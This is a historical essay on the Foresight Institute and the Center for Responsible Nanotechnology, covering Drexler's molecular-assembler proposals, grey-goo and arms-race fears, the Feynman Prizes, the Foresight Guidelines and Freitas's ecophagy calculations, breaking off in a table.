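# The Foresight Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology: nanotechnology risk work before AI safety

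## What molecular nanotechnology was and why its proponents expected danger

The Foresight Institute, which began work in 1986, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), which followed in December 2002, are American organisations that set out to prepare society for molecular manufacturing, a technology nobody had built. It would make products in quantity by placing molecules in programmed positions. The founders believed that it would probably arrive within decades, that it would make most goods very cheap, and that an accident or a war with it could kill everyone. So the organisations wrote safety guidelines, research agendas and scenarios, and lobbied governments to take up the issue. Molecular manufacturing still does not exist, but some of the people involved went on to work on the risks of artificial intelligence, and many of their arguments were reused in that field.

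The founding text for both groups was *Engines of Creation*, a popular book by K. Eric Drexler (1986), then a research affiliate at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The book described a kind of machine, a route to building it, and reasons to fear it.

### Machines that place molecules

Coal and diamond are both carbon, but they differ in price because their atoms are arranged differently. Human technology has always arranged atoms crudely. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2007), a free reissue of the book, Drexler writes that people still handle them "in unruly herds". A potter bakes clay, a chemist mixes molecules in a vessel and lets them collide, and a chip factory projects a pattern of light onto silicon. Drexler called these methods, none of which controls where a particular atom goes, bulk technology. He used "molecular technology" and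 "nanotechnology" interchangeably for technology that would let the maker control where particular atoms go.

Drexler's evidence that such control is possible came from living cells. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a definite shape, which lets it do mechanical work. Proteins pull on one another in muscle, and a rotary motor drives some bacteria through water. Ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, link amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA, a working copy of a gene. Drexler compared the ribosome to a metal-cutting machine tool controlled by punched tape. Biologists had also taken ribosomes apart into more than fifty molecules, mixed these in a test tube, and got working ribosomes back. Richard Jones, a physicist and critic of Drexler's designs, grants in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on his blog Soft Machines,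 that cell biology proves sophisticated nanoscale machines possible. The later scientific dispute was over whether the kind of machines Drexler wanted to engineer could work too.

Drexler proposed only starting with proteins, because they stop working when dry, freeze when cold and cook when hot. Engineers would design new proteins, use them as tools to build tougher structures, and use those to build better tools. One of his examples is an enzyme-like machine that lays down carbon atoms in layers to make a diamond fibre. Biochemists in 1986 could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some despaired of designing any. Drexler answered that designing a protein is a different problem from predicting how a natural one folds. Natural proteins had not evolved to fold predictably, but an engineer could choose sequences that do.

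This route led to the assembler, which the Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies* defines as a general-purpose device that guides chemical reactions by positioning molecules. Drexler imagined a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, in a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Conveyors bring in molecules, a device reads a tape made of a long molecule whose bumps encode instructions, and the arm moves each piece to its place, where a chemical reaction bonds it. The physicist Mark Gubrud, quoted in the same book, likened the assembler to a programmable catalyst. It would speed up a reaction by bringing the reactants together, as an enzyme does, but a user could choose the reaction and where it happened. Drexler wrote that some possible objects would remain beyond any assembler,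 and the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in Drexler's book only in a section heading.

Laboratories now use the word "nanotechnology" for nearly any work on materials and devices smaller than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and most of that work is not the molecular nanotechnology Drexler proposed. A chemist who grows carbon nanotubes in a furnace, for example, makes very small things by bulk methods. At one of Foresight's own conferences in the late 1990s, according to *MIT Technology Review*, the talks dealt with carbon nanotubes, molecular wires, the motors in living cells and nanofabrication. The US government programme that was to spend nearly $3.7 billion over four years set aside nothing to study Drexler's proposals, according to an article excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Let the nanotech wars begin*. The two fields also raise different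 safety questions. A nanoparticle may be toxic, as any new chemical may be, but Drexler's worst fears were about machines that copy themselves, which nanoparticles cannot do.

### The doubling calculation

An assembler that can follow the instructions on any tape can build another assembler from a tape that describes one. Combined with that tape, a tape reader, equipment for processing chemicals and a small computer, it becomes a replicator, a machine that contains both the equipment and the instructions needed to copy itself.

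Drexler estimated how fast a replicator could copy itself. He allowed about a million atoms for each arm and 100 million for the computer, reached a total below 150 million, and then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. He also assumed that the replicator could handle a million atoms a second, close to the rate at which the fastest enzymes process molecules. He considered this modest because an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm should be able to swing about fifty million times as fast. At that rate, assembling a billion atoms would take 1,000 seconds, or nearly seventeen minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes to copy itself in good conditions.

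Drexler then imagined one replicator in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every 1,000 seconds. Because each copy also builds copies, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. If only the original built copies, it would make 36 in that time. Drexler calculated that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, outweigh the Earth in less than two days, and outweigh the Sun and all the planets combined four hours after that.

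Anyone can check these figures. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, which gives the following.

| Doublings | Time | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 hours | 1.4 milligrams, a grain of sand a millimetre across |
| 66 | about 18 hours | more than a ton |
| 138 | about 38 hours | more than the Earth |
| 157 | about 44 hours | more than the Sun and planets |

The arithmetic is correct, but the growth it describes is physically impossible past its early stages. Drexler acknowledged this at the end of the passage, remarking that the bottle would run dry long before then. The calculation assumes unlimited feedstock in the right chemical form, unlimited energy and no trouble getting rid of heat. Heat alone would limit growth within the first day. If each atom released one electronvolt as it settled into place, a fraction of the energy in a typical chemical bond, the doubling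 that brought the mass up to a ton would give off about four megawatts inside a third of a cubic metre. The last doubling before the replicators matched the Earth's mass would require half a planet's worth of feedstock to travel thousands of kilometres in seventeen minutes. Bacteria also multiply by doubling and face the same limits. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist, worked out in 2000 what such limits would mean for replicators loose in the environment.

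When other people retold the story, they tended to leave out the bottle. A 1987 editorial in the home-computing magazine *Compute!* repeated the figure of 68 billion machines after ten hours, but described them building copies of themselves from "air or mud".

### Accident, abuse and the race to be first

Drexler worried about an accident with a replicator that could live off the natural world, because one that needs a bottle of prepared chemicals is no threat outside the bottle. He pictured artificial plants, with leaves no better than the solar cells of the day, crowding out real plants. He also pictured tough artificial bacteria that ate anything, spread like blowing pollen and turned the biosphere to dust within days. His circle called this the grey goo problem. The replicators need not be grey or gooey, but the name was meant to convey that something able to displace all life might be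 duller than a single species of crabgrass. Drexler concluded from this scenario that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers," a sentence that Freitas and Merkle quote.

This fear rests on the claim that evolution has left living things far from the limits of what physics permits, so a designed competitor could beat them. The claim is reasonable, but it does not show that anyone would build such a competitor by mistake. CRN later listed what grey goo would need in one tiny package: the ability to move, a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light, complete blueprints and computers to read them, a metabolism to break down random matter, and the means to turn the results into new machines. A machine that makes goods in a factory does not need most of these. Drexler himself came to agree. In *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004), the Foresight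 Institute announced a paper in which he and Chris Phoenix of CRN argued that manufacturing does not require free-moving replicators.

Deliberate abuse is harder to dismiss, and the 1986 book gives it at least as much weight. Drexler wrote that a state needs rare isotopes and much special hardware to devastate the Earth with nuclear weapons, whereas a destructive replicator could start as a speck of ordinary elements. A state could also use computer-controlled replicators to infiltrate a territory, take it over and help govern it, which it could not do with bombs. He was as worried about what governments might do at home. They could use machines to watch and listen to a whole population cheaply. A state whose factories and armies ran without people would also no longer need its subjects, and that need had given even tyrants a practical reason to keep them alive.

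Self-replication would make a small lead in an arms race matter much more. In an ordinary arms race, a one-month lead gives a state one extra month's output of tanks. If its factories can double in number every day, the same lead gives it thirty doublings, a factor of about a billion, unless materials or energy run short first. Drexler therefore expected that the first state to build working assemblers could create a decisive military force faster than its rivals could respond. Companies and governments would pursue the technology anyway for medicine, computing and profit. Each would have reason to hurry, and some would do so at the expense of safety.

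### Thinking machines

Drexler treated artificial intelligence as part of the same problem. At the start of a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", he wrote that replicating assemblers and thinking machines together "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". The introduction to the *Drexler Smalley Debate* later highlighted these words.

Drexler distinguished social AI, which would understand and imitate human beings, from technical AI, which would deal with the physical world, mainly by doing engineering design. Technical AI could become very powerful without being able to pass for human in conversation. It would speed the development of assemblers, which would make far better computers. Drexler estimated that a brain-like device built from assembler-made parts might run a million times faster than a biological brain, completing a year of thought in about half a minute. Because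 each technology would speed up the other, a forecast that assumed no progress in one would underestimate how fast the other would advance.

Drexler thought that AI systems able to work together could out-think whole societies, just as replicators might out-compete whole ecosystems, and that being superior in this sense would not make them good. A government that controlled such systems would no longer need cooperative humans for planning and policing, as rulers always had. Yet he also counted on automated engineering for defence, because he doubted that unaided human designers could produce adequate protection in time.

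### What Drexler wanted done

He considered stopping the research and rejected the idea. A country that gave up the work would leave it to others, and a worldwide ban would be very hard to verify, since the steps towards an assembler look like ordinary progress in chemistry, biotechnology and computing. Freitas and Merkle later argued that attempts to block the research will fail, and that they will mainly slow down the responsible groups who would have built defences. The second premise needs more support than it usually gets, because it assumes that a defence can be built and that a head start helps the defender more than the attacker.

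Drexler's alternative was for the democracies to cooperate to develop assemblers first and use their lead for protection rather than conquest. Gubrud objected to this approach in a paper in the Foresight Institute's archive. He warned that relying on unilateral "peace through strength" put the world on course for its next great war, and that assemblers would eventually require an integrated international security system. Drexler's own premises strengthen the objection. If the first state to succeed gains decisive power, a rival that sees itself falling behind has a motive to attack before the leader finishes, even if the leader means well.

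Drexler suggested ways to use the technology without letting it escape during the early period, when a few laboratories would have assemblers before anyone had defences. A limited assembler could make only certain products. A sealed assembler lab would hold a general-purpose system in a container that let energy and information through but not matter, so engineers could experiment freely and take out only their results.

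Containment of that sort cannot last once many groups can build their own assemblers, so for the longer term Drexler proposed active shields. These defensive systems would be in place before an attack or accident, and would find and destroy dangerous replicators. He modelled them on the immune system, in which white blood cells attack what they recognise as foreign, because the biosphere had never evolved to resist such machines. But a shield would itself be a vast population of autonomous machines spread through the environment, with authority to destroy things. Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in 2000 that any such defence looked "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it." A shield could cause the damage it was meant to prevent if it misidentified something harmless as a threat, or if its owners turned it on their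 enemies.

Shields had to be ready early, so Drexler wanted engineers to design them before they could be built. Foresight's glossary calls this exploratory engineering, which means designing and analyzing systems that are physically possible but that nobody yet has the tools to build. Engineers could settle much of a shield's design on computers while assemblers were still years away. But weapons designers could do the same, and this would make the breakthrough more abrupt, because whoever built the first assembler would already have many finished plans for it to build from.

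All of this depended on governments and the public telling sound technical claims from nonsense about machines that did not yet exist. Drexler thought existing institutions did this badly, because committees met in private and journalists gave the loudest expert the most space. He adapted a 1960s proposal by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, often known as the science court, and called his version a fact forum. Advocates on each side would state their main factual claims, and a referee would help them find points of agreement. They would cross-examine each other in public on the rest, and a technical panel would then write down what seemed known and what remained uncertain. The forum would leave policy to elected governments. Drexler also hoped for a public hypertext network, in which readers could follow a link from a false claim straight to its refutation.

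## The Foresight Institute's first years, 1986 to 1998

Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* appeared, with his wife Christine Peterson and James C. Bennett. The institute's *About* page now lists only Peterson and Drexler as founders, but Bennett sat on the first board. Many early members came from the L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space, and wanted a smaller group that concentrated on nanotechnology. Peterson had been the L5 Society's secretary and chapters coordinator. The two causes were similar in that known physics allowed both space settlements and assemblers, but nobody could yet build either.

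The Foresight Institute was tiny in 1988. The masthead of *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) lists three directors: Drexler as president, Peterson as secretary-treasurer, and Bennett. The institute had four advisers, including the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and Arthur Kantrowitz, who had proposed the science court and had chaired the L5 Society for years. Letters were arriving by the hundred, but Foresight had only just begun a database of volunteers and was still looking for an executive director, a post Peterson held by 1997.

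As one of Foresight's early projects, Peterson proposed a "BioArchive" of frozen tissue from endangered species, from which nanotechnology, then decades away, might restore them. She argued that the project suited Foresight because the benefit was large for the effort. The institute could educate people and coordinate them at the start, then step back. The founders reasoned similarly about policy. They thought assemblers would have little direct effect for many years, but people's expectations of them could already influence decisions, and a small group could hope to influence those expectations.

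The Bootstrap Institute's *Christine L. Peterson*, a biography for a Stanford colloquium, describes Foresight's purpose as maximising the benefits of coming technologies and minimising their drawbacks. The two aims required different forecasts. In one talk, Drexler advised people relying on nanotechnology to plan on it taking twenty years, and people who feared a competitor would get it first to plan on ten. He called both estimates conservative.

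### The newsletter and the conferences

Foresight's newsletters kept scattered supporters informed. The National Museum of American History's *Foresight Institute Newsletter Collection* holds an almost complete run from 1987 to January 2004. Much of the content was technical. In the October 1988 issue, Russell Mills reported that biologists knew the amino acid sequences of more than 8,000 proteins, and that this number was doubling about every two years. They knew the three-dimensional shapes of only about 400 and were adding about forty a year. A protein's function depends on its shape, so this gap mattered to anyone hoping to build machines from proteins.

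In the same article, Mills stated an early safety principle, writing that "we do not want self-reliant assemblers." A living cell has to carry most of the machinery for its own upkeep and reproduction, but an engineer can leave some of it out of an assembler. Mills expected assemblers to depend on people for information, energy or help in copying themselves, so that they could not function alone. He presented this mainly as a way to let designers use materials that evolution never had. This dependence would also prevent the runaway growth that Drexler had warned of, but only if every builder adopted the principle.

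In the spring of 1988, Drexler taught a ten-week course on nanotechnology to about fifty students at Stanford. Most of it covered physics, chemistry and computation, with later sessions on warfare and policy. The first Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology took place in Palo Alto on 27–29 October 1989, with 150 invited participants. The Foresight Institute's *1989*, a retrospective on the event, lists researchers from IBM, AT&T Bell Labs, DuPont and the University of Tokyo. DuPont also gave money. The organisers wanted protein designers, chemists, microscopists and computer scientists to meet, because building an assembler would require work in all their fields and few of them knew one another.

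The programme also covered the technology's consequences. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who became one of the field's main theorists, spoke on controlling self-replicating systems. Lester Milbrath asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology responsibly, and the economist Gordon Tullock assessed its economic effects. Yet Drexler opened by telling the audience that "the U.S. must join in or risk being left behind." Japan's government had made molecular systems engineering a national priority, and its delegation was in the audience. Appealing to national rivalry is a good way to get research funded, but it was an odd choice for Drexler, who feared that rivalry would lead to an arms race.

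A second invitation-only meeting in 1991 was meant to help researchers find collaborators outside their own fields. In November 1992 Foresight held a general conference for entrepreneurs, policymakers, students and investors, and from 1993 it often added a day of tutorials before the technical sessions. Members who pledged five years of support became Senior Associates and had their own gatherings. Foresight advertised the May 1999 gathering as a meeting for 200 people.

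### Hypertext and open criticism

Foresight worked toward the public hypertext network that Drexler had wanted for linking false claims to their refutations. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the Foresight Institute's history of the organisation, says such a network would also lend credibility to claims that stayed open to attack and drew no effective criticism.

Peterson wrote in 1988 that companies had shown so little interest that Foresight had considered funding a system itself, as a last resort. Then Autodesk, which made the AutoCAD design program, agreed to buy 80 per cent of Xanadu, a hypertext project that had relied on volunteers. Autodesk's chairman, John Walker, told Foresight that Drexler's book had helped persuade the company. Xanadu's developers announced a first product for small groups within eighteen months. By November 1995, however, Foresight's members were working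 on the World Wide Web instead, and one task at that month's gathering was to add "back links", which would show someone reading a page who had criticised it elsewhere. Ordinary web links don't show this because they run only one way.

The method depends on competent critics replying. Many scientists ignored molecular manufacturing, and their silence could have meant that they found no error or that they had never looked. Kantrowitz argued at the 1989 conference that research should be open rather than classified. Foresight also thought that open development by a large consortium would give other countries less reason to suspect a secret weapons programme. However, open development would also give weapons designers access to the results.

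### New organisations and a policy book

In 1991 Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, gave money for two sister organisations. The Center for Constitutional Issues in Technology was to work on public policy questions raised by new technologies. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM) was to do and promote research. Its goal was to develop nanotechnology faster, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Kim Eric Drexler*. Drexler became a research fellow at IMM and designed molecular-scale machine parts, including a simple pump, a differential gear and a device for fine control of motion during assembly. IMM's interests also included feasibility, applications and "embedded safeguards", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile of its chairman, Neil Jacobstein.

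Drexler testified on molecular manufacturing before the US Senate's Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space in 1992. The outreach continued through the decade, and at a 1998 members' gathering Merkle was due to describe his dealings with federal research funders in Washington. In the abstract of a conference talk that year, *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, Drexler argued that decisions on matters such as health care and climate depend on assumptions about future technology. He thought planners partly extended existing trends and partly assumed, without saying so, that little would change.

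*Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, is the fullest early statement of Foresight's policy thinking, and the institute has put it online. The book begins with the world most analysts then expected, in which technology changes little over fifty years. It then imagines primitive assemblers arriving in that world, perhaps in ten to twenty years, and tells four stories about what happens next.

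- **Uncritical enthusiasm.** Environmentalists, industrialists and health campaigners all want the benefits, and nobody holds back. A military research group builds a replicator that eats everything. The authors call this absurd, partly because people had already published warnings.
- **Suppression.** Democracies outlaw the technology after primitive assemblers exist. Open research stops, but governments start secret programmes and extremists work underground, until disaster comes from outside democratic control.
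- **Rivalry.** Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps the details to itself. Europe and the United States follow, trade quarrels weaken the old alliances, and military planners find ways to strike first that no defence will be ready to stop.
- **Cooperation.** Researchers publish openly, which lets countries inspect one another's work as they collaborate. The democracies coordinate their policies and restrict exports of critical technology to dictatorships.

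The case against suppression is the most detailed. It starts with nuclear weapons, which spread from one country to two in 49 months, and to three more in the next fifteen years, although each bomb needed large amounts of exotic material. Chemistry needs no such material. Thousands of chemists already knew how to make new molecules, some of them in illegal drug laboratories, and a high school student had built a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, for a science fair. This is good evidence that a ban would be hard to enforce. But in the story the ban comes only after scientists have built assemblers and published how, so it doesn't show whether countries could slow the work earlier, while it still depended on a few large research programmes. The case against trying that would have to rest on Drexler's 1986 objection that nobody could verify such a ban.

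The hopeful story also assumes that abundance would end conflicts over resources, so the officials who take nanotechnology most seriously see the least reason for war. But governments fight over other things too, and the dictatorships subject to the export controls would still have strong reason to develop the technology quickly. The chapter calls for international cooperation and regulation but gives little detail on who would inspect laboratories or what would happen to a country that refused.

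### The Feynman Prizes

Foresight awarded its first Feynman Prize in 1993. The prize is named after the physicist Richard Feynman, who discussed building things atom by atom in a 1959 talk, and his name lent respectability to a disputed idea. The historians McCray, Mody and colleagues (2016) report in *Exploring Nanotechnology's Origins, Institutions, and Communities* that the talk was almost forgotten for some thirty years, and they count Drexler among the few people who cited it before the late 1980s.

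The first prize went to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology. He had modelled a hydrogen abstraction tool, a molecular tip that would pull a hydrogen atom off a surface and leave a reactive spot where a builder could attach something else. Experimental and theoretical work were both eligible, but Foresight gave special consideration to entries that clearly led towards a general-purpose assembler. In 1995 Nadrian Seeman won for building cubes and other three-dimensional shapes out of DNA. From 1997 Foresight gave two awards a year, one for theory and one for experiment. Merkle, by then also an adviser to IMM, shared the theory award in 1998.

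The annual prizes recognized some important work early. David Baker won one in 2004 and Fraser Stoddart in 2007, and both later received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Neither had built an assembler. The awards brought Foresight into contact with respected chemists and physicists, most of whom were working on less ambitious projects.

The separate Feynman Grand Prize was closer to Drexler's original goal. It offers $250,000, mostly from the investor Marc Arnold and James Von Ehr, a software entrepreneur who founded the nanotechnology company Zyvex. Freitas and Merkle date the prize to November 1995 and say its rules require a team to build both of the devices below.

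| | Robotic arm | Computing device |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | A cube 100 nanometres across | A cube 50 nanometres across |
| Task | Move to a directed sequence of positions anywhere in a 50-nanometre cube | Add any two 8-bit binary numbers, discarding overflow |
| Performance | Accuracy of 0.1 nanometres or better, with at least 1,000 movements a second for 60 seconds | Correct answers, shown as raised bumps on an atomically precise, level surface |
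| Copies for the judges | At least 32 | At least 32 |

Signals may reach either device by sound, light, electricity, diffusing chemicals or mechanical means, but a mechanical input may use only one linkage that slides or turns on a single axis. That rule stops a team from putting the real machinery outside the cube. The required accuracy is finer than the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond, which is about 0.15 nanometres. The judges can destroy copies of the devices in testing. Neither device has to be able to replicate itself.

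The programmer Hal Finney (1996), in *Feynman Grand Prize comments*, an online discussion, thought the rules favoured one route to nanotechnology over others. Electrical inputs were allowed, but a fully electronic adder would lose unless it had a clumsy extra stage to make bumps. Another participant replied that this was deliberate, since Foresight wanted parts for an assembler and had no reason to reward better electronics. Finney's more serious objection was to the arm, because anyone able to build it would already have most of the abilities that the prize was supposed to encourage. He suspected that the rules were based on the assumption that progress would come through probe microscopes, which can place atoms precisely but make very little product. If it came through proteins instead, winning the prize might be only "an extra 'congratulations'" at the end. Thirty years later, nobody has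 claimed the prize, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* page.

### Promoter and watchdog

An organisation that wants a technology to succeed has reasons to play down its dangers, because donors and conference speakers may be building the technology and bad news may drive them away. Foresight could be accused of playing down dangers for these reasons. Von Ehr, one of the two main donors to the Grand Prize, owned a company in the field, and Foresight's sister institute existed to speed up development. The prize rules contain no safety condition. In the thirty years to 2016, Foresight added awards for students, communicators and a government official, but none for work on safety.

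Foresight's answer has to be pieced together from *Unbounding the Future* and the institute's own history. It rests on Drexler's 1986 argument that someone would build the machines anyway, so responsible people would do more good by working on the technology than by opposing it. *Unbounding the Future* also argues that a focus on cooperation and regulation would keep people who wanted to solve old problems and people who wanted to avoid new ones from splitting into separate camps.

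There is some truth to this. In the 1980s hardly anyone except nanotechnology's enthusiasts believed in it enough to worry about it, so there was no one without a stake in the subject to act as a watchdog. The founders also published the worst cases in popular books, which did them some harm. In its history, the Foresight Institute concedes that grey goo was a major obstacle to getting many scientists to take Drexler seriously. Those scientists did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible.

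A watchdog must sometimes be able to recommend stopping, or at least slowing down. Foresight had decided from the start that stopping would not work, so it could argue only about how to proceed. Speed made sense if a less responsible developer was close behind, but the leading rival Drexler pointed to in 1989 was Japan, a democracy and American ally, and so one of the countries he wanted as partners. Faster research would also leave less time to prepare the defences he thought essential. Foresight had set exact specifications for a robotic arm by 1996, but it did not begin drafting safety rules for developers until a workshop in 1999.

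## The Foresight Guidelines, 1999 to 2006

The workshop took place in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999, with Foresight's sister organisation IMM as co-sponsor. The Foresight Institute lists twelve participants, including Drexler, Peterson and Bennett, who had made up its first board. The others were Ralph Merkle, Greg Burch, Tanya Jones, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker, Philippe Van Nedervelde, the University of Tennessee law professor Glenn Reynolds, and IMM's chairman, Neil Jacobstein, who became the chief author of the later versions of the guidelines. They wanted rules that organisations paying for molecular nanotechnology research would adopt, so that developers would regulate themselves before badly informed outsiders regulated them.

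The Foresight group took its model from biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes between species, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. They suspended the most worrying experiments and met in 1975 at Asilomar, near Monterey, to work out how to resume. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued rules for this work, known as recombinant DNA research. The Foresight group liked the precedent because the biologists had prepared in advance. Privately funded researchers, who did not have to follow the rules, sent in their experiments for review anyway, and the NIH relaxed the rules as experience accumulated.

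Biologists had more to gain from following guidelines than nanotechnology researchers did. The NIH funded much of American biology, and a university that broke its rules could lose its grants. The biologists had also stopped their own experiments and needed rules to restart them. Foresight funded hardly any laboratory work, and nobody had a replicator experiment to resume.

Foresight discussed the draft at meetings in May and November 1999, and Merkle attached it to his testimony to Congress in June. Jacobstein presented it at Stanford in January 2000, where he promised to cover risks "not usually talked about in the research community," according to the transcript, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*. The participants were still debating whether the text was ready for wide release when Bill Joy's warning about self-replicating technologies appeared in *Wired* that spring. Freitas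 reviewed the draft, Merkle and Jacobstein revised it, and Joy suggested changes at a Foresight session in May. The first public version, numbered 3.7, came out on 14 June 2000, according to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

### Rules and safeguards in version 3.7

The central rule of version 3.7 was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." A developer could still use them inside a sealed vat. The Guidelines were weaker on evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system and mutation outside sealed laboratories, which they only "discouraged."

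The drafters also thought that anyone should be able to have nanotechnology products that didn't threaten global security, but that only "responsible actors" who had agreed to the Guidelines should get the technology to make them. Companies and governments that refused to agree should, if possible, lose access to patents and markets. Insurers could offer discounts to developers who certified that they complied, an incentive that grew out of one of Joy's suggestions. The drafters hoped that later versions would be specific enough for legal enforcement, with laboratory certification, random inspections and stiff penalties.

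Most of the engineering effort went into ways of keeping a replicator dependent on its owner. In one of them, the broadcast architecture, an outside computer transmits instructions, and each machine carries out the step it receives without storing the whole plan. A machine that escapes the transmitter's range still has its tools but no longer receives instructions for what to build. The owner can also stop every machine at once by switching off the transmitter. Since an eavesdropper could record the transmission and replay it, the instructions should be encrypted.

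Another safeguard makes the machine depend on a "vitamin", a substance or fuel that does not exist in nature and that the machine cannot make. The designer builds an essential part around this substance, and the operator supplies it along with the feedstock. If each copy needs one unit and the operator supplies a million, the machines can make at most a million copies, however much other material they find. Biologists used the same idea in the 1970s, when they bred a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that needed special nutrients to survive. The method fails if the machine can use a common substance instead.

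Neither safeguard is permanent if the machines can evolve, because a mutant might need less help. When a cell copies its genes, a single error usually leaves an organism that still works. Occasionally an error helps the organism leave more descendants, and such improvements build up over generations. The Guidelines prevent this in machines by having them store and copy their blueprints only in encrypted form. Suppose the cipher works on blocks of 128 bits, and the machine decrypts a block only to read it. If one bit changes during copying, about half the bits in the decrypted block change too, in no useful pattern. A block has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so even if a trillion of them described a working machine, an error would produce one of those only about once in 3 × 10²⁶ attempts. Almost every miscopied machine therefore fails outright, and natural selection has no slightly altered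 variants to act on. The designer must pick the cipher with care, because some common ciphers pass a one-bit error through to the decrypted text unchanged.

Encryption also makes a machine harder to hijack. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, found this the most interesting idea in the Guidelines. He wondered whether cells had evolved their own encryption against viruses, which hijack a cell's machinery.

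Version 3.7 also recommended expiry dates, audit trails for replicating systems, and control wiring that runs through the whole device so that no part works alone. Jacobstein later argued that enough such layers could make a replicator "arbitrarily safe". That is plausible for accidents, provided the layers fail independently. If each of three safeguards fails once in a million cases, all three fail together once in 10¹⁸, but a single design error that affects all of them removes that advantage. The calculation does not apply to sabotage or deliberate misuse, since somebody who wants a dangerous replicator will leave the safeguards out.

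### Joy and relinquishment

Joy worried mainly about deliberate misuse. He was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and Markoff (2000) reported his 20,000-word essay as a break with the computer industry's usual optimism. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products could copy themselves and small groups could misuse them without rare materials or large plants. He did not trust defensive systems to keep up. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous lines of research, and cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. Under his proposal, scientists would adopt a code of conduct and inspectors would check that laboratories complied.

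Drexler had said much the same about the danger in 1986, so the dispute was mainly over the remedy. The Foresight group replied that a perfectly effective ban might remove the risk, but a 99.99 per cent effective one would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, added that states had violated the biological weapons treaty on a massive scale from the start. He accepted that controls on nuclear weapons had partly worked, but only with help from the scarcity of raw materials.

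Freitas and Merkle reprint a historical warning from Reynolds. In 1875 Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets, and seventy years later German rockets fell on London. The example is weaker than it looks, because the German army paid for its rockets and the British army was free to do the same. The 99.99 per cent argument also depends on the assumption that the few who evade a ban could develop the technology alone. A secret group without open journals, trained recruits or equipment suppliers might need decades longer. Even an imperfect ban could therefore allow more time to prepare defences, though it would also slow that work.

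Some replies focused more on Joy than on his proposal. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) accused him of ignoring people who had studied these dangers for years. But Joy reached an audience that they had not. According to *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to the subject, and one of them, the ETC Group, later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

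In practice the two sides moved closer together. Freitas and Merkle came to favour banning the most dangerous replicators outright and regulating safer machines more lightly, much as governments ban nerve gas but let people buy bleach. They also quote Joy, in late 2003, as wanting to do everything possible to give "the good guys a head start." But Joy wanted to restrict research itself, while Freitas and Merkle wanted to restrict only certain machines. Their approach is safe only if it remains hard to get from a permitted nanofactory to a forbidden replicator. To address this, Foresight proposed restricting the manufacturing technology to responsible actors, but it never gave a test for who was responsible.

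### Freitas's numbers on ecophagy

The argument over defences depended on how much warning a defender would get. In April 2000, Freitas (2000) made the first serious attempt to calculate the warning time in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He preferred the term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the whole environment, to "grey goo". He thought replicators capable of this were very unlikely to arise by accident.

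Freitas started with the fastest growth he thought physically plausible. The simplest suitable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If every new part went to work immediately, the total mass after time *t* would be

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and τ is 100 seconds. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and are about 23 per cent carbon, which allows for some 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. That is 7 × 10³² times the starting mass. The natural logarithm of this ratio is about 76, so the process would take 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

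Real replicators would have to travel and find materials. Wind blowing at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread them across the Earth from a single site. An attacker could cut this to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites. Shortages of particular elements could slow them further. Existing designs for nanomachine parts used much more sulphur than living things contain, which might make copying up to 41 times slower. A designer could try to use less sulphur.

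Heat sets a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, a typical figure for wasteful chemical processing. At that rate, converting the whole mass of the biosphere would release 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth that is 4°C warmer radiates roughly 10¹⁶ watts more into space. Dividing the first number by the second gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months, Freitas's best-known figure. Faster replicators would heat the planet more and be easier to notice. His results for the last doubling, when the replicators consume the remaining half of the biosphere, depend heavily on efficiency.

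| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|
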